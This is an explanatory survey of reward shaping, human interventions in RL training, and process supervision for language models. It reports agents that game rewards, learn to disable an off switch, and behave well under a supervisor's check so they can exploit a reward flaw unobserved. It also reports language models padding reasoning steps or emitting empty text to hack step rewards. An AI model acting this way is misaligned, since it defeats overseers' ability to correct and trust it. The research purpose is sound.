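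Suppose the task reward makes going left worth 10 and right worth 8, and the expert's advice to go right is worth 5 in the long run. The learned potential is then 0 for left and −5 for right. Shaping subtracts this potential, so the agent estimates 10 for left and 13 for right. Adding back the initial potential of zero leaves these estimates unchanged, so the agent goes right, whereas adding back the current potential restores them to 10 and 8, so it goes left.

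The earlier result on average shaping rewards was already a sign of the problem. If the shaping reward comes to equal the advice, the agent is in effect training on the task reward plus the advice, and no method that does this with arbitrary advice can guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. The failure did not appear in the original experiments because they used only helpful advice.

To expose it, Behboudian and colleagues used a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and advice that added 1 for every move away from the goal. The original method never learned the optimal policy, even with more random exploration. An agent that added back the current potential did. But with good advice, this corrected agent learned more slowly than one without any advice. The potential of a recommended action keeps falling as advice accumulates. If the agent learned a value while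 the potential was −2 and now corrects it by adding −3, the advice counts against the action it recommends.

Their remedy, *policy invariant explicit shaping* or PIES, leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the advice, separately, and chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on the agent is an ordinary learner, so it reaches the optimal policy whenever an ordinary learner would. To do so, it must still explore enough to replace behavior it learned from bad advice.

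PIES is a form of action biasing, but it adds the long-run value of following the advice, whereas Knox and Stone added the feedback predicted for the next action. This lets the agent plan towards situations in which it can follow good advice. If the advice is a person's praise, PIES could also bring back the positive circuits described earlier, at least until ξ reaches zero.

In the two-by-two grid, PIES found the optimal policy despite bad advice, and with good advice it learned slightly faster than an agent without advice. Good advice also sped up learning in the larger grid and on the pole task. Behboudian and colleagues did not test bad advice on those two tasks, and all the advice came from formulas, not people. They also chose C to suit the advice, setting it to 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good. A designer who knew the advice was bad would leave it out. One who doesn't know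 its quality risks wasting good advice if C is small, or prolonging the harm from bad advice if C is large.

### Correcting a reward that is wrong

PIES would not help a trainer who wants the boat to race, because looping still earns more reward than racing once the advice has faded. To correct the behavior permanently, the trainer has to change the reward itself.

*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) presents ITERS, a method for combining human feedback with an existing reward. Developers often train an agent, notice something wrong, adjust the reward by hand and train again. ITERS automates this process. The agent trains for a set number of steps, and the program then shows a person the episodes that score best under the current reward. Those episodes are sensible ones to check when the reward may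 be wrong, because an agent that exploits the reward scores well.

The person marks where an unwanted stretch of behaviour begins and ends, and can explain the objection in one of three ways. A feature explanation names part of the state, such as a car's speed. An action explanation names the actions taken, such as repeated steering. A rule explanation gives a condition, such as exceeding a certain number of speed changes.

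The program uses the explanation to generate similar cases. It keeps whatever the person named and randomises the rest. If the explanation is a rule, it generates random stretches that satisfy the rule. A neural network then learns to predict how many times the person has marked a given stretch. When training resumes, the agent receives the original reward minus a penalty of λ times the network's prediction for the most recent steps. If the person marks the same behaviour again in the next round, the penalty grows.

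Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS in three environments, each with a reward that left something out:

| Environment | What the reward left out | What the simulated user marked | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-by-five grid | Any cost for turning | Four turns in a row | The turning actions |
| Motorway driving | Any cost for changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | The car's sideways position |
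| Stock management | The cost of deliveries | More than five orders in a week | A rule counting the orders |

In the grid, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step forward and 0 for turning. Walking six squares to the goal returns about −5 and turning on the spot returns 0, so the agent spins. The penalty makes walking better only if it lowers a spinning agent's return by more than 5 over an episode, so the designer has to choose λ to meet that condition.

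Gajcin and colleagues report that ITERS can correct the faulty rewards. They intended the explanations to reduce how often a person has to give feedback, but in these tests a program gave the feedback by applying the conditions in the table. The program therefore always detected the fault and gave a fitting explanation, which is the hard part for a person.

### Explanations that are too broad or too narrow

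In the grid example, the penalty's effect depends on how the person explains their objection. The agent can turn only clockwise, a quarter-turn at a time, so it never needs more than three turns to face any direction. Penalizing four turns in a row therefore stops the spinning without affecting any efficient route. If the person had objected to turning in general, the penalty would also apply to the turns the agent needs to reach the goal.

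Suppose the person marks the same spinning but names the agent's position as the reason. The program then keeps the position and randomises the actions, so the network learns that lingering on that square is bad. This penalty is too narrow, because the agent can step to the next square, losing 1 point of reward, and spin there. It is also too broad, because it covers anything else the agent does while staying on the first square.

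A rule can also penalise acceptable behaviour and miss behaviour that should be penalised. In the stock task, the reward should include a cost for every delivery but doesn't. The rule penalises a sixth order in a week even when heavy demand justifies it, and it allows five orders every week even when two would be enough. In the motorway task, a car can change lanes twice in every five steps without meeting the condition for a mark.

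Repeated review corrects explanations that are too narrow better than those that are too broad. When an explanation is too narrow, the agent tends to move to a similar version of the same fault, which the person can mark at the next review. An explanation that is too broad removes acceptable behaviour, and the person may never notice that it is missing. The training data do little to correct this, because the network's only unmarked examples come from an agent trained on the faulty reward, and the program marks those too if they match the explanation. The number of marks never falls, and ITERS gives the person no way to label a stretch of behaviour as good. To undo an overly broad penalty, the person would have to start again or lower λ, which would weaken every other correction too.

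## What happens when a person can stop the agent or take over?

With ITERS, the person reviews behaviour after it happens. That may be acceptable in a simulated grid, but not if the agent is a car heading for a pedestrian. A person watching in real time can block an action, replace it or end the episode, and each of these is an *intervention*.

When a person intervenes, the environment receives a different action from the one the agent proposed, so the training program needs a rule for what to record. Depending on that rule, the agent learns to behave better, to rely on the person or to avoid being stopped.

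### Three ways to record an intervention

Suppose the boat in the simplified race starts to turn into the lagoon. The person takes the wheel and steers the boat straight on, and it then races to the finish. Under the game's own rewards, racing to the finish earns 10, while looping the whole time earns 45.

The program can store the person's action as if the agent had chosen it. The data then record that the boat went straight and earned 10. An algorithm that estimates the value of each action learns more about going straight but nothing about turning in, because the boat never turned in. If the agent looped in earlier episodes, its estimate for turning in stays near 45, so it keeps trying to turn in. Some methods also train the policy to copy the person's action, which makes the agent less likely to turn in but doesn't change the estimate.

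Another option is to credit the outcome to the action the agent proposed, minus a penalty p. Turning in then returns 10 − p. Without the penalty, turning in would return as much as going straight, because the person always repairs the mistake, and nothing would train the agent to stop relying on the correction. RLIF, an earlier method that *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews, gives a negative reward when an intervention starts. It doesn't need the person's corrections to be nearly optimal.

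The program can also end the episode when the person objects, so that the agent loses whatever it would have earned afterwards.

| What the program does | Return for going straight | Return for turning in |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the person's action as the agent's | 10 | No new data |
| Penalises the agent's proposal | 10 | 10 − p |
| Ends the episode | 10 | 0 |

These figures assume that the person never misses a turn. Suppose instead that the person catches a share m of the attempts, and that the boat loops for the whole episode whenever it gets through. With a penalty, turning in is worth m(10 − p) + (1 − m) × 45 on average, so going straight is better only if

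p > 35(1 − m) / m

If the person catches 90 percent of the agent's attempts to turn in, a penalty of 4 is enough to make going straight the better choice. If the person catches half of them, the penalty has to exceed 35. If the person ends the episode instead, turning in is worth (1 − m) × 45, where m is the fraction of attempts caught, and going straight is better only if the person catches more than about 78 percent.

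Ending the episode works as a deterrent only if it makes the agent lose future reward. As with early stopping, a penalty on every step can give the agent an incentive to get itself stopped.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

An ordinary agent learns that an action is disastrous by trying it or something like it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked whether human intervention could let an agent learn without a single catastrophe. They chose what would count as a catastrophe in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. The agent could avoid each of these by changing its action just beforehand, so the overseer didn't have to be good at the game.

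For about four and a half hours per game, one of two researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any catastrophic action before it took effect. The program replaced each blocked action with a safe one and penalized the agent. It also recorded each situation, the agent's proposed action and whether the researcher had blocked it. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. They set its threshold low, accepting that it would block some safe actions in order to avoid missing catastrophic ones. The Blocker took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, which ran at full speed, and stayed in place afterward.

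Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight from the human and then the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it hadn't been trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder, partly because an agent can score more by dying. If it dies at the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where it scores more than it could on the second. The first Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick. But after 16 million frames the agent found another, moving along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. The Blocker's training data contained nothing like this, so it failed to block it, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight.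 The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. This cut the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, though never to zero. Without oversight, the rate was 0.005.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a penalty alone, without blocking, would prevent catastrophes. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but never stopped entirely. In Pong, the agents seem to have forgotten the penalty. Once an agent had mastered the game, it no longer met the forbidden zone, and as its network kept changing, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. The agent stopped attempting catastrophic actions when the researchers froze the network and had it always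 take its most likely action. Always taking the most likely action did not help while the network was still learning. An agent may therefore have to relearn a penalty it rarely receives by causing another catastrophe.

The human time for this scheme is the product of three numbers: the seconds a person needs per observation, the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. For Pong, this was

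0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

The middle number was low only because an untrained agent tries catastrophic actions all the time. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, it rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that had already learned this, they would have needed 110 days to collect the same 120 examples. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the player can fall off ledges in many rooms, they estimated that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges, and that watching it would take a person at least a year. They concluded that the scheme, as built, would not scale even to other Atari games.

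### Taking over a robot

Saunders and colleagues used the human mainly to reject the agent's actions. In robotics, an operator who takes over usually also shows the robot what to do. The best-known system of this kind is HIL-SERL, from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and researchers use it as the standard baseline for newer methods.

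*SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a training loop similar to HIL-SERL's. The operator first steers the robot through the task several times with a hand controller. The robot then practises by itself, and the operator can press a button at any time to take control. Operators step in often at first and less as the robot improves, and learning is faster when their corrections are short. HIL-SERL stores these corrections twice, once with the original demonstrations and once with the robot's own experience. The algorithm draws half of each training batch from the demonstrations and corrections, so the robot's far more numerous attempts don't dominate training.

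Three later methods changed different parts of this loop, and each research team ran HIL-SERL on its own tasks for comparison. The table shows how often the robot succeeded without help after training.

| Task | HIL-SERL | Newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting an industrial connector | 65% | 100% (SHaRe-RL) |
| Pressing a bell | 98% | 100% (OHP-RL) |
| Pushing a ball | 36% | 70% (OHP-RL) |
| Moving a sandbag | 16% | 68% (OHP-RL) |
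| Peg in hole, easy | 100% | 100% (Res-HIL) |
| Peg in hole, hard | 94% | 96% (Res-HIL) |
| Inserting a vent lid | 84% | 100% (Res-HIL) |
| Routing a cable, two cameras | 0% | 88% (Res-HIL) |
| Routing a cable, three cameras | 0% | 100% (Res-HIL) |

HIL-SERL therefore did well on short tasks with a clear contact point and poorly on longer or less predictable ones. All these figures come from the developers of competing methods, so they may understate how well HIL-SERL can perform.

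SHaRe-RL reduces what the robot has to learn. A script handles the routine approach to the socket, and the robot learns only to insert the connector, which is hard because the clearance is 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres. The robot controls three directions of movement instead of six, and a force limit tightens when it touches something. After three hours of training, it succeeded in all 20 test attempts, averaging 3.5 seconds compared with 4.5 for a skilled operator. Operators tended to align the connector in one direction at a time, while the robot learned to adjust several at once. A version that only imitated people reached 80 percent success and then stopped improving.

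With the same demonstrations and script, the success rate was 100 percent with human takeovers and 45 percent without them. The share of time under human control fell to zero by the end of training. Each method had only two training runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, though the gap is wide.

OHP-RL, which Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, introduced, also keeps the action that the operator rejected. When the operator overrides the robot, the program stores both actions for the same state. It then trains the policy to move towards the operator's action and away from the rejected one, alongside ordinary training on the task reward. A second network sets the strength of this pull in each state, using the target

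strength = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᴬ)

where A is the estimated return of the operator's action minus that of the action the robot would take now. If the two are equally good, the strength is 0.5. If the operator's action is better by 2, it rises to about 0.88, and if the robot's is better by 2, it falls to about 0.12. The operator's influence therefore fades in the states where the robot has overtaken them. When Mo and colleagues fixed the strength at 0.5 everywhere, success on the bell task fell from 100 percent to 76. Without the task reward, it fell to 34.

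Another experiment tested takeovers in which the operator knows that something is wrong but doesn't demonstrate the right move. In the sandbag task, every takeover moved the robot to a safe area. An earlier method that copies the operator's actions dropped from 66 percent to 30, and OHP-RL also dropped, from 68 percent to 52. Copying these takeovers teaches the robot to retreat, while OHP-RL compares the retreat with the rejected action, which still teaches the robot what to avoid.

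### Penalising the steps before a takeover

*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) combines the person's action with a penalty. It freezes a policy that has learned to imitate 20 demonstrations, then trains a second policy to correct it. The robot carries out the frozen policy's action plus this correction. The correction is zero at first, so the robot begins with what it learned from the demonstrations. When the operator takes over, the difference between the operator's action and the frozen policy's action becomes an example of the right correction.

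The takeover also lowers the reward for what the robot did just before it. If i counts backwards from the last step under the robot's control, starting at zero, the program changes the reward r to

r − λρⁱ

where λ is the size of the penalty and ρ sets how quickly it fades. With λ = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 and three penalised steps, the penalties are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the largest for the step nearest the takeover. Earlier steps get less because they are less likely to have caused the trouble.

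Each takeover then lowers the return by 0.35 in total. Success adds 10, so an episode with 30 takeovers would have a negative return even if the robot finished the task. Early in training, when the robot needs the most help, the penalties could hide the only reward from which it can learn what the task is. Iavorskaia and colleagues therefore penalise only the first few takeovers in each episode. They use much milder settings than this example (λ = 0.05, ρ = 0.6 and a limit of two takeovers), so the penalties can lower an episode's return by at most about 0.2. However, a third or fourth mistake in the same episode then carries no penalty.

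The training limit was 20 minutes for the easy peg task and 45 for each of the others. After the first 10 minutes, Res-HIL succeeded 92 percent of the time on the three-camera cable task, compared with 0 percent for HIL-SERL, and 64 percent of the time on the hard peg task, compared with 30 percent. On the peg tasks, Res-HIL also spent a smaller share of the time under human control, and on the easy one that share fell almost to zero.

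The operator's time was better spent this way than on recording more demonstrations. A policy that imitated 100 demonstrations, which took 30 to 60 minutes to collect, did worse than the final Res-HIL policy on all five tasks.

Most of the benefit came from copying the corrections. On the easy peg task, the full method reached 100 percent in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, it was at 92 percent after 30 minutes and still needed help. Without the copying, it reached only 20 percent. These tests covered only the easiest task, so they don't show how much the penalty contributes to the cable results.

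The vent task shows a limit of storing corrections. The robot was supposed to insert one edge of the lid and then the other, because pushing it straight through could damage the parts. HIL-SERL's 84 percent success rate counts only lids inserted in the right order, and would be 100 percent if it included those pushed through. Its successful attempts took about 2 seconds, compared with 6 for Res-HIL. If the training reward also accepted the shortcut, an agent that learned values from stored corrections would have had a strong incentive to take it.

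The operator may still be needed when the takeover rate falls. *UniIntervene++* points out that systems with human takeover generally still rely on a person to monitor the robot and decide when to step in. Its own method gives those decisions to a second learning agent and keeps the person as a backup.

### Learning from being stopped

Sometimes a person can only stop the agent. A passenger in a self-driving car may order it to pull over without being able to say which manoeuvre was the problem, and often there isn't a single one. In Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, the observer's irritation builds up. Each action in each state has a hidden cost c, and the probability that the observer ends the episode at a given step is

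1 / (1 + e^−(C − b))

where C is the total cost so far and b is a measure of the observer's patience. If b is 4 and each annoying manoeuvre costs 1, the chance of a stop at any one step is about 2 percent before the first such manoeuvre, 50 percent after four and 88 percent after six.

A fixed penalty when the person stops the agent fits this situation badly because it falls on the last manoeuvre, although the earlier ones contributed just as much to the stop. The same manoeuvre is also riskier late in the episode than early on, and an agent that sees only the road can't tell how far into the episode it is.

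Tennenholtz and colleagues instead estimate the hidden costs from whether the observer stops the agent at each step. This is much easier than learning from one verdict per episode, because steps without a stop also provide evidence. The estimated total cost becomes part of the agent's state, and the program discounts future rewards by the probability that the agent will still be running. Where the costs are uncertain, the program uses a low estimate so that the agent will explore.

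In a driving game that rewarded overtaking, a simulated passenger disliked the car collecting coins. The method scored 8.7, against 5.9 for a standard algorithm with a fixed penalty for each stop and 5.3 for one that ignored the stops. For a more realistic test, five people watched recorded drives and ended them when they felt continual discomfort. The researchers trained a model on 512 of these decisions and used it as the passenger. The method then scored 8.3 and the fixed penalty 7.4, but this difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Adding a penalty based on the estimated costs raised the method's score to 11.8, but it made results worse in the coin test and in two of four small arcade games.

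According to Tennenholtz and colleagues, avoiding a stop and maximising reward are the same aim, because an agent that runs for longer collects more reward. This holds in their model, where rewards are never negative and the agent can influence the passenger only by driving differently. If the agent could also access the passenger's stop button, it would have the same incentive to disable it.

### Will the agent learn to resist?

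Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, wanted an agent that learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. Roughly, interruptions during training should not affect the policy it eventually learns, so that it would behave optimally if they stopped. They proved that some common algorithms, including Q-learning, already have this property, and that others, such as Sarsa, need only a small change.

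The two algorithms differ in how they value the next state. After taking action a in state s and reaching s′, they move their estimate Q(s, a) towards

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually comes next

Suppose the person always steers the boat past the lagoon. Q-learning values the approach to the lagoon by the best action available at the mouth. If it estimates 45 for turning in, it uses 45, even though the person never lets the boat turn in. Sarsa uses the action the boat actually takes, going straight, and so learns that the approach leads to 10. If there were another route to the targets that the person couldn't see, Sarsa would learn to prefer it, while Q-learning would value it no higher than the approach past the mouth.

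*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended this analysis to almost any rule for changing an agent's actions, including rules that inspect its whole policy. The paper compared Q-learning, ordinary Sarsa, "virtual" Sarsa and an evolution strategy. Virtual Sarsa draws a′ from the agent's own policy instead of using the action that was carried out. The evolution strategy varies a whole policy and keeps the changes that raise its total reward.

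One of their environments illustrates the differences. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but 10 percent of the time it ends up in the other one. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3.

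An honest agent chooses reality and completes the task everywhere. Without discounting, it earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 on average. The table gives the same calculation for the policies the algorithms learned.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
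| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa act as if the supervisor didn't exist, so the supervisor catches them nearly every time. Ordinary Sarsa accounts for future interventions but not for how its policy affects the current one, so it avoids the supervised place instead of behaving better there. The evolution strategy finds the policy with the highest return, which is to behave well in the simulation so that the supervisor lets it exploit the flaw in reality. Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs.

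Q-learning did worst by the usual measure, but Langlois and Everitt consider it and virtual Sarsa arguably the most desirable here, because these agents openly try to exploit the flaw, which shows the supervisor that the reward is wrong. The drawback is that the agents never improve in response to the supervisor, who has to keep blocking them.

The same indifference can be harmful, because an algorithm that ignores changes to its actions does so whether they come from a supervisor or from damage the agent has done to itself. In another of the paper's tests, a supervisor could halt the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while the other two algorithms learned to disable it. In a different test, the agent could earn a small reward by drinking whisky, after which most of its movements became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank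 the whisky, and the other two avoided it.

A designer can sometimes get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing what to record. If the program stores the movement the agent intended, the drunken stumble becomes part of how the environment responds, and Q-learning learns to avoid whisky. If it stores the action carried out, as with the off switch, Q-learning ignores the change to the agent's action. This works only when that change depends on the agent's chosen action in the current state, not on its policy as a whole.

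OHP-RL and Res-HIL both value the next state using an action from the robot's own policy, as virtual Sarsa does, and store the operator's action as the one carried out. On this theory, the stored takeovers alone shouldn't teach the robot to avoid the operator or depend on one. But Res-HIL's penalty lowers the reward for the robot's own actions, which would affect what any of these algorithms learns. The robot can avoid the penalty by doing the task properly or by failing in ways the operator doesn't notice.

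The proofs assume that the agent keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state and carries out each of those actions again and again. Robots that use neural networks and practice for less than an hour don't come close to meeting these assumptions. Human blocking can break the second assumption even in a small problem, because the agent never carries out an action that the person always blocks. If the person always stops the boat from turning into the lagoon, the agent's estimate for that turn stays what it was when the person arrived, and the boat may turn in the first time nobody takes the wheel.

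## How are intermediate steps evaluated in language-model training?

A language model writes its reasoning down, so people can check it line by line afterwards instead of judging it live, as they must with a robot's movements. Developers can then use these judgements in training. *Outcome supervision* judges only the final result, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right, while *process supervision* judges each step towards it. A step may be a line of reasoning or, for a model that uses tools, one turn in which it searches the web, runs a program or edits a file.

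An outcome reward gives the same score to a solution with one mistake and a solution that makes no sense, since both end in a wrong answer. It also rewards a model for reaching the right answer by bad reasoning. Process supervision can distinguish these cases because it scores each step, but every step then needs a judge, and the model learns to satisfy that judge.

### Human labels on school maths

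*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. It used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Annotators read the model's solutions and marked the first step with a major mistake. Earlier steps counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. After removing unreliable annotations, the researchers had 1,560 labelled solutions with 9,856 step labels.

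They used these labels to train a *process reward model*, which predicts after each step whether the work so far is correct. They also trained an *outcome reward model*, which predicts after each step whether the final answer will be right. The outcome model needs no human step labels, because a program can check the final answers.

For each test problem, the language model wrote 96 solutions. The researchers then chose one by majority vote on the final answer or with the help of a reward model. The last column of the table gives the share of chosen solutions with the right final answer that contained at least one wrong step.

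| Training | How they chose a solution | Wrong answers | Wrong steps behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
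| Imitation of written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on the outcome model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Training a model on final answers alone produced about as few wrong answers as training it to imitate full solutions, and it needed only a few tokens of human text per question instead of hundreds. But more of its correct answers came from bad reasoning. One solution correctly concluded that a man uses 12 face masks every two days, after claiming that "there are 2 days in a day".

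The last row is surprising because the outcome reward model was trained without step labels, yet its predictions matched the human step labels 85 percent of the time and the outcome labels it was trained on only 77 percent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to recognise correct steps more easily than it can check a final answer by working it out itself. They warn that this may be specific to maths, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks a bad step can help, as when an assistant manipulates a user into giving a higher rating.

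The step error rates are also noisy. The 19.8 percent figure would be 7.9 percent if both annotators had to object to a solution, and 31.7 percent if one objection were enough.

### Choosing which solutions to label

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. They hired people to label each step as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They then built reward models from GPT-4 and used them to select the best of 1,860 solutions to each test problem. The process reward model selected a correct solution for 78.2 percent of the problems, compared with 72.4 percent for the outcome reward model and 69.6 percent for a majority vote.

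The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of process supervision. More human labels would have been too expensive, so the researchers used their large process reward model to label solutions for training smaller reward models. When these smaller models learned from identical solutions, process supervision still did better at every amount of data tested.

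Solutions with obvious mistakes teach a reward model little, so the researchers favoured labelling solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. The reward model had to be wrong about at least one step in each. In a test with the simulated labeller rather than human ones, each label chosen this way was worth about 2.6 uniformly chosen ones. The method depends on having answers that a program can check. The researchers tried to keep retraining the model that selected the solutions, but this was unstable and brought no further gain.

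Lightman and colleagues used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the solver. They scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct, so ten steps at 0.95 each would score about 0.6, and an extra step could never raise the score. Reinforcement learning normally adds rewards instead, and it keeps changing the solutions as long as their scores rise.

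### Labels from sampled completions

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human labellers with an automatic method. For each step in a solution, a second language model completes the problem eight times from that point, and a program checks the answers. The step's soft label is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer, and its hard label is 1 if at least one does. The researchers trained their reward model on the hard labels for about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder dataset.

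Math-Shepherd then used its process reward model for reinforcement learning, with a reward at the end of each step. A model with 7 billion parameters improved from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on GSM8K and from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on MATH. When trained with an outcome reward model instead, it reached 81.8 and 31.3 percent.

These labels measure whether a step can lead to success, not whether it is correct. If the completing model recovers from a mistake one time in ten, the mistake has a 57 percent chance of receiving a positive label after eight attempts, because one success is enough. A correct step in a very hard problem may receive a negative label because every completion fails later.

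### Why adding up step scores can fail

Suppose a process reward model gives 0.9 to any correct step, and these rewards are added together. A solution with five useful steps earns 4.5, and one with 20 trivial but correct steps earns 18. The language model gains more by padding than by solving the problem, just as the boat gained more by circling the targets than by racing.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters could increase its reward by adding steps that did not help solve the problem. Reinforcement learning on correct answers raised the model's accuracy on MATH from 24.9 to 30.6 percent. When step scores from a reward model trained on automatic labels were added, accuracy was 11.2 percent after the first pass through the data and then fell further. Asked for the tenth term of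 a number sequence, the model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Solve", which scored 0.93. It then wrote single words and an emoji as steps, reaching a total reward of 146. The late steps scored only 0.1 or 0.2 each, but every positive score added to the total.

Several fixes change how the scores combine. The table applies them to three solutions, leaving out any reward for the final answer. Every step scores 0.9 except the middle step of the third solution, which is wrong and scores 0.2.

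| How the scores combine | Five useful steps | Twenty trivial steps | Five steps, one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 18 | 3.8 |
| Clipping at 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Differencing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Lowest score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Change in chance of success | 0.7 | 0 | −0.3 |

The first two fixes come from Gao and colleagues. Clipping replaces each score r with

min(r − η, 0)

where η is a threshold, here 0.8. Good steps earn nothing and poor ones lose reward, so padding can't help. But the safest course is then to write very little, and only the reward for a right answer gives the model a reason to attempt a risky step.

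Differencing gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last one is worth only the reward for the answer. From any earlier step onwards, the later scores cancel:

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + r₃ = r₁

The training algorithm credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards. This credit equals the step's own score plus the final result, however many steps follow, so the totals in the table are equal even though the wrong step receives only 0.2. The scores cancel much as they do in potential-based shaping, but the subtraction is reversed and the first step's score remains in the total. Because the model chooses its first step, the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't apply.

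In Gao and colleagues' experiment, training on answers alone gave an accuracy of 30.6 percent, compared with 30.3 percent with clipping, 30.7 percent with differencing and 31.4 percent with both. The fixes prevented the collapse but added less than a percentage point on this model. The gain was slightly more than a point when the model sampled each word according to its probability instead of always choosing the most likely one.

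### The lowest score

When developers use process reward models to choose among finished solutions, they often judge each solution by its worst step. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) based their fix on this rule in *Stop Summation*. Their method, PURE, gives the solution's lowest step score to the worst step and every step before it, because those earlier steps led to the mistake. Later steps receive nothing.

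In one study, researchers trained a process reward model on human labels released by Lightman and colleagues, then used its scores to train models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. When they summed the scores, training collapsed at step 25. The reward model gave planning higher scores than calculation, so the model being trained learned to plan without solving anything. By step 80, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter maths model on five tests had fallen from 39.5 percent to about 30 percent.

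With the lowest-score rule, the same model matched the accuracy of one trained on checked answers in about 30 percent of the training steps. Cheng and colleagues report a final average of 49.3 percent, but their five test scores average 48.3 percent, the same as with checked answers, so the main benefit was faster training.

Reward hacking returned at training step 270, when the model began to answer maths problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these harmless openings high scores. A solution with nothing to criticise also has a high minimum step score. This reward hacking occurred in every run that relied only on step scores.

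Supplying the right answers to a tenth of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3 percent. Most of that gain came from one competition, where the score rose from 60 to 82.5 percent. Even with checked answers, another run collapsed when the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores. The answer checker began to accept long, repetitive solutions that happened to contain the right answer, and within five updates the model learned to repeat itself.

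### Rewarding progress

*Rewarding Progress* (2024) instead scores each step by how much it changes the probability of eventually reaching a correct answer. In the table, this probability starts at 0.3. The useful solution raises it to 1, the trivial steps leave it unchanged, and the wrong step leads to a wrong answer and lowers it to 0. A true but useless step earns nothing, and padding can't accumulate reward, because the changes always add up to the final probability minus the initial one.

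The probability of success depends on which model is attempting the problem. *Rewarding Progress* argues for using a separate model, the prover, instead of the model in training. If the model in training never solves a problem, its own chance of success is zero before and after every step, so it would receive no signal. A prover that sometimes succeeds can show that a step helped. But a prover that always succeeds, wherever it starts, would also provide no signal, because its chance of success would never change.

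When the researchers used such predictions to guide a search for solutions, accuracy was more than 8 percent higher than with outcome reward models, and the search was 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. In training, the method still relies on estimates, so a model could learn to write steps whose value the predictor overestimates.

### DeepSeek's objections

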